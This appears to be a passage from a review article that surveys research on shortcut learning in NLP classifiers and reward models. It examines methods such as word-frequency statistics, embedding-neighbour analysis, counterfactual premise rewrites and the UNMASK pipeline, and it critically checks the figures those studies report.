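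The rule seems to carry some information, because it helped in training. Du and colleagues trained a second model to be less confident on the examples the rule picked out. On MultiNLI's "hard" test examples, which a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, its accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary training. In a control that used a slightly extended score, they shuffled the scores among the examples, and accuracy fell to 73.7%.

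Their clearest evidence comes from a shortcut they planted in the training data. They added a double quotation mark to the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples and trained DistilBERT on the result. When every hypothesis in the hard test set had the mark, the model labelled every example as entailment. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples was still 82%, so the usual test did not reveal the shortcut.

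### Counting shortcuts in five models

Bihani and Rayz applied the rule to five models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART) and eight datasets, using the top three tokens. The lowest share of predictions counted as shortcut-based was 51.3%, for ALBERT on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The highest was 97.4%, for BERT on TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the kind of answer they need. For a task with two labels, the estimate from Zipf's law puts the rule's chance level at about 75%, which is more than any of the models reached on CoLA. Bihani and Rayz describe every result as above chance because it exceeds 50%, but that isn't the chance level of this rule.

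They also ran the models before fine-tuning, the training on labelled examples that turns a general language model into a classifier. For some models, especially on CoLA, the count was higher before fine-tuning than after. A classifier that hasn't seen any labels can't have learned which words go with them, so a good part of the count must come from common words that happen to be among the top three.

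As the "awesome" example showed, the rule also fails to test whether a word is spurious. In AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, "President" and "Minister" count as shortcuts for world news. In TREC, question words count as shortcuts too, though they are often the best evidence available. Bihani and Rayz grant that such words can be genuine clues, but argue that the models rely on them too heavily. For example, one model classified an article about US relations with "oil-rich" Venezuela as business instead of world news. They also report separately the predictions for which the rule found only function words and punctuation. These predictions were more common for irony and hate speech. This breakdown is more useful than the total, but the percentages still measure reliance on frequent clues, whether or not those clues are spurious.

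Their main claim concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into groups B by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. Their results on CoLA fit this conclusion, since BERT had both the most shortcut-based predictions (66.7%) and the lowest calibration error (0.11). But on TREC, BERT again had the most shortcut-based predictions, and its calibration error of 0.39 was the highest of the five models.

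The calibration errors for two-label tasks also look doubtful. On SST-2, models with an F1 of 90% to 95% have an ECE of 0.44 to 0.47. A classifier with two labels is never less than 50% confident in its choice, so an ECE this high would require a confidence close to 50% on nearly all its correct predictions. Perhaps the calculation used the probability of one fixed label as the confidence for predictions of either label.

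A hypothetical example is enough to prove the weaker claim, that good calibration doesn't rule out shortcuts. Suppose a clue agrees with the label 90% of the time in both the training and the test data. A model that predicts from this clue alone, with 90% confidence, is perfectly calibrated on the test data.

### How fine-tuning moves a word

If a model learns to treat "movie" as criticism, its internal representation of the word should change. Chew, Lin and colleagues looked for this change in RoBERTa in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023). They ran each of the 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary through the model by itself and averaged the output vectors to get one vector per token. A token's neighbours are the tokens whose vectors point in the most similar directions.

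To know in advance which correlations the training data contained, researchers filtered a set of Amazon reviews until every review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. They filtered a set of online comments in the same way to link "people" with toxicity. The neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "disappointing" and "flawed" afterwards. The neighbours of "book" changed from words like "library" and "store" to ones like "perfect" and "remarkable".

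Chew and colleagues turn this into a score for each token:

score = (1/K) · Σᵢ | f*(nᵢ before) − f*(nᵢ after) |

Here nᵢ is the token's i-th neighbour, K is 100, and f* is the probability that a reference classifier trained on unfiltered data assigns to the positive (or toxic) label. "Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points and "people" 28.7. "Film" scored only 0.03 although it means almost the same as "movie", so the model had learned something about the word "movie" rather than its meaning. With a model trained on unfiltered reviews, "movie" scored only 0.09.

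The model's behaviour changed along with its vectors. The model trained on filtered reviews got 95.7% of similarly filtered test reviews right, but only 53.3% of unfiltered reviews that contained "book" or "movie". A model trained on unfiltered reviews got 95.6% of those same reviews right. Penalising changes to RoBERTa's parameters during fine-tuning on filtered reviews raised accuracy on them from 53.3% to 91.3%, which suggests that the displaced vectors at least partly caused the errors.

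These correlations were perfect, which real ones rarely are, but Chew and colleagues saw the same movement when the words agreed with the label only 80% or 90% of the time. They also saw it for "Spielberg" in SST-2, where 92% of the name's occurrences are in positive sentences. Its neighbours changed from similar names, such as "Goldberg", to words like "exquisite" and "remarkable". In the online comments, the neighbours of "Canada" changed from other countries to insults.

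The score is less convincing as a way to find unknown shortcuts. Without unbiased data, Chew and colleagues had no independent reference classifier, so they used the fine-tuned model itself. Human raters considered 53% of the 50 highest-scoring tokens in SST-2 spurious, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' attention-based method. For the Amazon reviews and the online comments, the figures were 40% and 43%. One reason may be that fine-tuning should also move genuine words. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so a general language model may place them close together, but a sentiment classifier has to separate them. The score detects words whose role has changed, whether or not the change is justified. It also shares a drawback with the single-word probe, because each vector comes from a word without a sentence.

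### Many small biases at once

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested about 50 words per label together, on ordinary test examples. They chose the words with the highest z in the training data, leaving out function words. They then sorted the test examples that contain these words into two groups. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples, so a test contradiction with "nobody" goes into the "usual" group, and an entailment with it goes into the "unusual" group. (An example can be in both groups because of different words.)

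Serrano and colleagues reason that if a model has not learned the correlations, its errors should be spread evenly over the two groups. A permutation test reassigns the errors at random and computes the probability p that the usual group would do at least as well as it did. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large three times each on SNLI, QQP (deciding whether two questions mean the same) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question).

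They then tried to remove the correlations from the training data by weighting each example. They chose the weights so that, for every word that occurs at least 100 times, the weighted examples containing it were spread as evenly as possible over the labels. The table shows the average deviation from an even spread before and after reweighting, and the p-values of models trained on each version.

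| | SNLI | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words balanced | 3,866 | 3,770 | 4,386 |
| Deviation for single words | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.154 → 0.047 |
| Deviation for word pairs | 0.059 → 0.122 | 0.134 → 0.173 | 0.215 → 0.224 |
| p, original data | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.006 to 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| p, reweighted data | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.26 to 0.76 | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

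On SNLI and QQP, the models still did better on the usual examples after training on reweighted data. On QNLI, there was weak evidence of bias before reweighting and none after. The comparison leaves out MultiNLI because its words were already so evenly spread (0.022) that reweighting made them less even (0.084).

Pretraining isn't the only source of the remaining bias. Serrano and colleagues trained LSTMs from scratch on the same data, and these still showed strong evidence of bias on all three datasets after reweighting. For QQP, the p-value fell from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to 10⁻⁷⁶², which is stronger evidence of bias, although in the text they describe the p-values as rising.

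They suggest two explanations. Reweighting gives the 13 unusual examples with "nobody" more influence, but a model learns less from a few heavily weighted examples than from many different ones. Reweighting also made the most common label more dominant for word pairs, as the table shows, and a model may relearn the old associations from those pairs. This is what one would expect from Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument against balancing.

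The small p-values don't measure the size of the bias, because a gap in accuracy of only a few points could produce a tiny p on a large test set. The test also depends on usual and unusual examples being equally difficult. An entailment with "nobody" might be hard, or wrongly labelled, for reasons unrelated to the word, and a model that ignored "nobody" would then do worse on it too. Serrano and colleagues mention the quality of unusual examples as a possible cause of the gap. The direction of the errors would be more informative, since a model that relies on "nobody" should mistake these entailments for contradictions in particular. Ravuru and Srivastava use such a comparison to screen suspected words before they check them with automated edits.

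### Changing the premise

None of this shows that a model ignores the premise, as a hypothesis-only classifier must. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models do. They started from SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, since the hypotheses in these pairs are the most likely to give away the label. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. One hypothesis has a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, and the new one puts her in the Sahara.

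A model that used only the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and get nearly all of the new pairs wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, got most of them right. Each cell covers 50 pairs.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. A word-counting model that saw both sentences reached only 16%, so the edits hadn't simply introduced new giveaway words. Srikanth and Rudinger found similar results (75% and 76%) on 300 examples of a related task, in which a model decides whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

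They conclude that a strong partial-input baseline shows that a full model could be ignoring the context, but not that it does. For SNLI, the 73% accuracy clearly rules out a model that ignores the premise. It doesn't rule out one that gives the hypothesis too much weight, because the same RoBERTa got 91% on the ordinary test set. They also say that accuracy was consistently above 70%, which leaves out the 42% result. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI often contain added purposes or details, and the model may have still treated these as a sign of "neutral" even after the premise confirmed them. But some of the edited pairs may simply be harder.

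### Swapping in a random premise

Rewriting premises by hand limits a study to a few hundred examples. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced each premise with one from another example, picked at random. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so the correct label is "neutral" or its equivalent. Among the examples for which a model had originally predicted some other label, they measured how often the replacement changed the prediction, and they call this share the model's attentiveness. They didn't simply delete the premise because a model might react to such an unfamiliar input in ways that reveal little about its normal behaviour, an objection that also applies to single-word probes.

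The table compares attentiveness with the best accuracy any model reached when trained on one part of the input. It covers up to 12 versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5.

| Dataset | Most common label | Best partial-input model | Attentiveness of full models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (NLI) | 52.7% | 63.2% | 97.0–100% |
| WANLI (NLI) | 48.3% | 55.7% | 97.8–99.8% |
| MultiNLI | 35.4% | 61.7% | 46.9–81.8% |
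| QQP (duplicate questions) | 63.2% | 78.8% | 97.1–99.9% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 55.8% | 58.6% | 78.7–100% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 33.4% | 98.5% | 97.6–99.5% |

When the answer was hard to predict from one part of the input, models given the full input mostly used the rest of it too. When one part was enough to predict the answer well, many predictions on MultiNLI stayed the same whatever the premise, but almost all predictions on QQP and SQuAD still depended on the rest of the input. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a model's reliance on such correlations depends mainly on the dataset, and that partial-input accuracy is a poor measure of it.

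QQP supports this better than SQuAD. The partial-input model for SQuAD was given the question with a random passage into which the researchers had inserted the correct answer. It could score well by picking out the phrase that didn't fit, so its 98.5% doesn't show how well the answer can be predicted from the question alone. The lowest figure for MultiNLI is also unrepresentative because it comes from a version of T5 that had barely learned the task (60.9% accuracy). Without it, the range is 64.3% to 81.8%. In five of the six model families, the larger version was more accurate on MultiNLI but less attentive.

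In-context learning, where a model learns the task from examples in its prompt, produced a similar contrast. Giving GPT-3 nine examples instead of none raised its accuracy on MultiNLI from 53.7% to 77.4% but lowered its attentiveness from 92.9% to 62.0%.

Both passes and failures on this test can be misleading. A model that only counts shared words passes easily, because random pairs share few, and this may contribute to the high scores on QQP. A model may also fail because its training data contained almost no unrelated sentences, as in PAWS, where the pairs nearly always share most of their words. When Elazar and colleagues added random pairs labelled "neutral" to MultiNLI's training data, the attentiveness of T5-large rose from 71.5% to 99.7% and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have stopped relying on the hypothesis, or it may just have learned to recognise unrelated pairs.

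The test doesn't work on every dataset either. In a sample of 50 random pairs from SNLI, "neutral" was the right label for only 70%, because many captions describe a man or a woman, and the two captions in a pair could be about the same person. Elazar and colleagues therefore left SNLI out, so their results and those of Srikanth and Rudinger don't cover any of the same data.

### The same pattern in current models

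More recent work also finds that the dataset matters more than the model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from NLI examples and tested eight large language models, along with a fine-tuned RoBERTa. They measured the share of a model's above-chance performance that remained:

R = 100 · (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

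Models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Size made little difference, as the versions of OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters kept 68% and 70% on MultiNLI. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, though these figures come from only 400 examples per task.

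The models might have remembered MultiNLI from pretraining. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new examples that none of the models had seen, using Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Of these, 168 imitate MultiNLI's style and 148 avoid its best-known clues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the examples that imitate MultiNLI than on those that avoid its clues. When the researchers instead removed the function words, which include many of the clues, the advantage reversed.

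However, a sentence without nouns is also an unfamiliar input. The experiment shows that current models can fall back on such clues when the text is damaged, but it doesn't show that the clues determine their answers to intact sentences.

### How both sets of results can be true

A model can both use a clue and read the premise, by adding up the evidence, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Suppose a model predicts "contradiction" if its score is above zero and "entailment" if it is below. The word "never" adds 1 to the score. Comparing the two sentences always moves the score toward the correct label, by 3 if the pair is easy and by 0.5 if it is hard. Easy pairs make up 80% of the data.

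This model's score for the word "never" alone is 1, or a 73% probability of contradiction, so a single-word probe detects the bias. Among pairs with "never", the model correctly classifies every contradiction and the easy entailments (−3 + 1 = −2), but not the hard entailments (−0.5 + 1 = 0.5). Its accuracy is 100% on usual examples and 80% on unusual ones, a difference that a permutation test would detect in a large enough sample. If researchers rewrite the premises to turn contradictions into entailments, the model classifies 80% of the new pairs correctly, which shows that it uses the premise.

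A random premise, unlike a rewritten one, contributes almost nothing to the score in either direction, so "never" determines the prediction, which stays the same. This may be why models look worse when researchers swap in unrelated premises than when they write new ones that clearly support another label. How often the clue determines the prediction depends on how strongly it correlates with the label in the training data and on how many pairs are hard for the model, and both vary by dataset.

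## Can shortcuts be found and confirmed without human labels?

Researchers who test a model for shortcuts usually start with a pattern they already suspect, and often have people write altered texts to test it. Ravuru and Srivastava tried to automate both steps. Their pipeline, UNMASK, needs no annotation beyond the class labels that come with any training set. A language model proposes patterns, and statistical tests discard most of them. The language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern, which shows whether the classifier's prediction changes. The main experiments tested BERT and RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI.

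### From a guess to a line of code

GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, reads 5,000 MultiNLI pairs in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch, it proposes up to five patterns that recur in the texts but aren't logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, it also writes a line of Python that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One line checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, including "never", "no", "not" and "didn't". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description, and GPT-4o rewrites code that doesn't match.

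The later stages all run this code. Asking a language model each time whether a pattern is present would be less reliable. Qwen3-32B was right 93.9% of the time on ten simple test patterns, but only 84.8% of the time on patterns that combined several conditions.

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MultiNLI, and 172 remained after the pipeline removed duplicates and faulty code. The pipeline then splits the 5,000 pairs, using 70% for discovery and 30% for replication. In each part, it tests whether a pattern is associated with a label, and it requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both. It corrects for multiple tests by limiting the expected share of false discoveries, a less strict method than the Bonferroni correction. It ranks the surviving patterns by a score that combines their odds ratio, how many of the label's examples they cover and how reliably they predict the label, then keeps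 the top ten.

### "Never" passes the statistical tests

In their introduction, Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction to the word "never", but according to their tables it belongs to the whole list of 21 negation words. About 32% of contradictions contain a word from the list, and 53% of the hypotheses that contain one are contradictions. The ratio for "never" alone may well be higher. Another pattern, in which exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", has an odds ratio of 5.58.

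Five of the ten selected patterns have "never" in their code, so they are partly versions of the same bias. Three others measure word overlap in different ways. The ten patterns therefore amount to far fewer than ten independent findings. The pipeline has rediscovered known biases, which is a reasonable first test.

Before any editing, a screening step checks whether the models mislabel entailment and neutral pairs as contradictions more often when the pairs contain a negation word. All ten patterns passed the equivalent check on both models.

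### Taking the word out

GPT-4o next rewrites contradiction pairs so that the code no longer detects the negation pattern but the pairs are still contradictions. Qwen3-32B labels each new pair without being given the original label. If its label differs from the original, or if the code still detects the pattern, GPT-4o receives feedback and rewrites the pair again.

For each accepted edit, the pipeline measures the shift in the probability of the associated label y:

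Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text)

(The paper prints the edited text in both terms, which would always give zero.) If the probability of contradiction falls from 90% to 82%, the shift is −8 percentage points. A pattern counts as used if the average shift is a drop of more than three percentage points, significant at the 1% level.

For the list of negation words, the probability of contradiction fell by an average of 7.9 points for BERT and also fell significantly for RoBERTa. This is much better evidence of reliance than the odds ratio, because the researchers changed the text and measured how the model's predictions changed. The table shows seven of the ten patterns. The paper doesn't specify which model produced the shifts, but it was evidently BERT, since RoBERTa's shift for the pattern in the sixth row was below three points.

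| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| more than half of the shorter sentence shared | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in exactly one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
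| any of 21 negation words in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "there", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and these results were the same in all three training runs of each model. RoBERTa's three exceptions all concern contradictions. The difference is clearest for the pattern in the sixth row, where the same edits caused a significant drop in BERT and almost none in RoBERTa. Dataset statistics could not have revealed this difference, because both models had the same training data.

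Ravuru and Srivastava also point to the pattern in the last row, which has the highest odds ratio but which they found neither model used. They take it as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. That is true, but this pattern is a poor example. Its average shift of −7.4 points is larger than that of a pattern BERT was found to use, and it failed the test because there were only 27 edited pairs. In the run for which the paper gives details, the effect was 0.32 standard deviations, compared with about 0.28 for the list of negation words, which had 421 pairs. With about 70 pairs, an effect of 0.32 would have passed. The paper puts the test's power at 0.34, which means it would miss an effect of this size about two times in three, so "not established" would be a better verdict than "not used".

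### What else did the edit change?

One of the paper's examples shows that a single feature can be hard to remove. The premise says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The hypothesis says that neither may, "because no one knows this construction style". After the edit, the temples "cannot use" the form because the style "is unknown". The sentence still contains a negation, but the code returns false because its list includes "can't" and not "cannot". The test therefore measures reliance on the listed words and may underestimate reliance on negation in general.

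The same edit also removed three other patterns and the word "all" from the premise. UNMASK removes several patterns together by default, so the shift measures the effect of the whole edit. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the shift as an upper bound on what each pattern contributes.

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that the label was still correct for 45 of the 50 from MultiNLI and 49 of the 50 from a set of online comments. The five MultiNLI failures were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. An error rate of one in ten is large compared with the effects. Suppose one contradiction in ten becomes neutral, and a perfect classifier lowers its probability of contradiction for those pairs from 90% to 10%. The average would fall by 8 points without any shortcut, about as much as the 7.9 points for negation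 words. The real contribution of label errors is probably smaller, because borderline edits would usually move a model less than that, but some doubt remains about whether "never" is a shortcut.

Rewriting a text can also introduce changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human preferences. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only the beginning. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, so comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

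Their solution is to rewrite twice. If y′ is the text without the attribute and y″ is a rewrite of y′ that puts the attribute back, then

effect = R(y″) − R(y′)

where R is the score. In the example, the second rewrite restored the vowel and again scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Both versions have gone through GPT-4o, so its habit of correcting errors cancels out. This works if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute. The first condition may fail for negation, since removing "never" while preserving a contradiction can require more rewording than putting it back.

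Reber and colleagues also tested a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, for which the length of a review should hardly matter. Single and double rewrites both gave estimates of length's effect near zero. But as the researchers made a larger share of the long reviews in the evaluation data positive, only the estimate from single rewrites drifted.

UNMASK compares each original text with a single rewrite, also by GPT-4o. Ravuru and Srivastava report no control edit that rewords the text but keeps the pattern. The edited pairs come from the models' own training data, so any rewording might make a model less confident. RoBERTa's near-zero shift for one pattern suggests that rewording alone doesn't always have this effect, but a control edit for each pattern would show whether it does in that case.

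### Why did removing "terrible" change nothing?

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on film reviews from SST-2 and IMDb. The patterns it found consisted of words such as "stupid", "excellent" and "terrible". Only five patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDb occurred often enough to test. Removing them changed BERT's probability for the associated label by an average of 0.3 points in SST-2 and 0.7 in IMDb, and the pipeline classified all of them as unused by BERT.

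Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, because the task measures sentiment words. They go further in an appendix, describing these words as correlations that models "have learned to ignore". This is hard to believe of a classifier that gets 92% of IMDb reviews right. More likely, the edit can't detect reliance on sentiment words. GPT-4o must remove "terrible" but keep the review negative, so it rephrases the criticism, and BERT presumably recognizes the new wording as negative too. The result shows that no single wording matters much, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores words of praise and blame.

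Long reviews also contain many such words, and removing one barely changes a probability close to 100%. Suppose each negative word adds 1 to a score that the classifier converts into a probability. If the score drops from 5 to 4, the probability falls from 99.3% to 98.2%, a drop of 1.1 points, which is well below the three-point threshold. If it drops from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability falls from 62% to 38%. The word has the same weight in both reviews, but only the second drop exceeds the threshold.

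Two of the paper's other results support this reading. According to the appendix, all eight IMDb patterns had passed the screening step, so BERT tended to predict the label associated with the words even when a review containing them had the opposite label. When the researchers erased the directions that represent these patterns from BERT's internal representation, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Erasure may remove other information as well, but one would not expect such a drop if these words did not affect the model's predictions.

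In Wang and colleagues' synonym test, a stable prediction marks the word as genuine, whereas in UNMASK it means that the model doesn't use the word. Neither conclusion follows from the stable prediction alone, because a model may keep its prediction if it has learned what both wordings mean, if other words in the text are enough, or if it never used the word.

### Identity words and insults

The pipeline's results on toxicity show that the test doesn't separate spurious from genuine patterns either. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, and many of the comments mention one of eight identity groups. UNMASK found ten patterns, and removing them reduced the predicted probability of toxicity in both models. Although nobody had specified which groups to look for, six of the ten patterns contained words for identity groups, and together these six covered every group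 except "male" and "female".

But the largest effect, a drop of 67 points for BERT, came from words like "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are relevant to toxicity just as "terrible" is relevant to a negative review, so by Ravuru and Srivastava's reasoning the pipeline should have returned nothing here. The language model was instructed to propose patterns that are irrelevant to the task, but it proposed insults. No later stage checks whether the patterns are irrelevant, so a person still has to look at the final list, though reading ten patterns takes much less time than annotating hundreds of words.

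A stricter test on CivilComments removed one pattern at a time and kept the others. On BERT, all ten patterns except interjections passed.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to repair the models. Their main method retrains only the model's last layer, using data in which each combination of pattern and label is equally common. They measured worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, which were the toxic and non-toxic comments for each of the eight identities. To see whether the elaborate search was worthwhile, they repeated the repair with patterns from simpler methods. All figures are averages of three runs, followed by the standard deviation.

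| Source of the patterns (BERT) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no repair | 59.0% ± 1.3 | 92.6% |
| ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% ± 6.9 | 90.4% |
| PMI words that pass UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2% ± 0.9 | 90.5% |
| a language model's proposals, unfiltered | 65.1% ± 4.2 | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% ± 1.9 | 91.0% |

UNMASK's result is close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers obtained with hand-labelled groups. The PMI list consisted entirely of insults and covered none of the eight identity groups. The comparison with PMI somewhat favours UNMASK, because one of its patterns can contain a list of words while each PMI entry is a single word. A longer PMI list might have included some identity words.

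The ranking also depends on how the model is repaired. A product of experts trains the main model alongside a simple one that is given only the patterns, so that the main model gains less from learning them. With this repair, PMI reached 69.3% and UNMASK 66.0%. For all eight groups, the patterns from UNMASK led to higher accuracy on non-toxic comments and lower accuracy on toxic ones than the patterns from PMI. When accuracy was averaged over the 16 combinations of group and toxicity, the difference was less than one point. Which result is preferable depends on whether a website's operators are more concerned about deleting harmless comments or missing abuse.

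The causal test contributed little to the repair. Using all ten patterns gave 70.7%, compared with 71.8% for the nine that passed the stricter test, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The test is mainly useful for showing what the model does. One run of the whole process on MultiNLI cost only about $10 in language model fees, most of it for the edits.

For NLI, a product of experts with UNMASK's patterns raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%, compared with 60.5% for PMI. This advantage is uncertain because the PMI figure comes from a single run and UNMASK's three runs varied widely on the HANS examples that test word overlap most directly. UNMASK scored between 37% and 75% on those examples, and PMI scored 40%.

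The pipeline can find only shortcuts that someone can write as a short test on the text. A test for length is easy to write, but a test for a writer's style or a vague topic isn't. The choice of language model seems to matter less. With the open model gpt-oss-120b in place of GPT-4o, the search proposed nine of the same ten patterns, though its final list omitted two that compare the two sentences.

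### Keeping the word and changing the label

Another automated edit keeps the suspicious words but changes the correct label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* starts from SNLI word pairs with a high log-frequency LMI, such as "nobody is". GPT-5-mini rewrites the premise so that the label changes, without altering the hypothesis. Two language models must then approve the result. Each suspicious phrase now occurs equally often with the old and the new label, so a model given only the hypothesis can't get both versions right.

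Jaimes tested ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, on 468 original texts and their edited versions. It got 81.6% of the texts right, but got both versions right in only 63.5% of pairs. These figures imply that it got exactly one version right in about 36% of pairs and neither in about 0.3%, as it would if it repeated its answer after the premise had changed. If it did as well on these originals as on SNLI overall, it got about 74% of the edited versions right. Srikanth and Rudinger found almost the same figure, 73%, when they tested RoBERTa on premises that people had rewritten.

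This test leaves the suspicious words unchanged, which avoids one of UNMASK's problems and makes it suitable for words like "never". But Jaimes reports only the overall result, so we can't tell which phrases the model relies on. Edited pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the phrase. And the two approving models were instructed to assume that anything the premise doesn't mention is absent from the scene, so some pairs that an ordinary reader would call neutral count as contradictions.

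After further training on 14,631 original pairs and their edited versions, the model got both versions right 81.0% of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in a fresh sample of ordinary pairs at each pass through the data kept SNLI accuracy at 88.4%, with the same gain on getting both versions right. The same pipeline produced the training and test edits, so part of the gain may come from learning how GPT-5-mini rewrites premises. A test on HANS or on human edits would have been more convincing.

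### Preference data, with and without a model

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first two stages of UNMASK to RewardBench2, a collection of chatbot answers that people preferred or rejected. In one part, 82% of answers longer than 300 words were rejected, compared with about 42% of shorter answers, a figure calculated from the reported odds ratio. Bullet points were also associated with rejection. In the safety part, answers that refused a request for personal information had 161 times the odds of being preferred. In another part, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed.

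The researchers found these correlations only in the data and did not test any reward model. Some may also be good reasons to prefer a response. For example, refusing to reveal personal information is often the right answer, so a reward model should probably favour it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features chosen in advance: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They examined 2,500 examples from the training data of four reward models to see whether each pattern was present. They then tested whether the models used each feature, using double rewriting to create pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. To judge whether the models should use it, they had three people vote on each of 100 pairs per feature.

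Ranking features by their imbalance in the training data would have put lists first, although jargon was the bigger problem. When only one of two training answers contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The reward models also favoured lists, but so did the people who voted on the rewritten pairs, and models and people disagreed in only about 15% of cases. For jargon, the imbalance was much smaller, at 54.4%, but they disagreed more than half the time.

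Using double rewriting, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found a length bias in five high-quality reward models, along with biases towards flattery and overconfidence. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for such biases without a list of features chosen in advance. It generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores, tests them on edited answers and discards those the results don't support.

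### Has anyone compared all three routes?

No published study appears to have used all three of attention, dataset statistics and human annotation to search for shortcuts in the same model and data. Wang and colleagues had raters judge words chosen by attention, but didn't rank the words by PMI or the z-test. Ren and Xiong compared attention with LMI, but used simulated reading times instead of annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues combined counts with human votes, but didn't use attention.

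An experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues on numerical ratings in IMDb reviews, such as "8/10", comes closest to a direct comparison. They first confirmed that BERT used the ratings by changing them to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones, which reversed 38% of the predictions. They then checked whether each method listed a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words. Gradients did so for 64% of the test reviews, integrated gradients for 78%, and the best combination of these with influential training examples for 99%. One of the top five words by PMI was a number, while the z-test placed ratings in its top ten but not its top five.

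Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn that these figures aren't directly comparable. PMI and the z-test each produce one list for the whole dataset, while the attribution methods produce one for each review, and every test review contained a rating. The experiment also didn't include attention weights or annotators' judgements of the words.

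## Do the methods carry over to large generative models?

The classifiers in the earlier experiments learned one task from a labelled dataset that researchers could read. A large generative model such as GPT-5 learns from a vast collection of text that its developer usually keeps private, and a user describes the task in a prompt. The model may produce an essay or an action instead of a label, and it may write a long chain of reasoning first. Researchers can't count words in training text they can't see, and they can't compute attention weights or gradients unless the developer publishes the model. Annotators can't go through such long outputs word by word.

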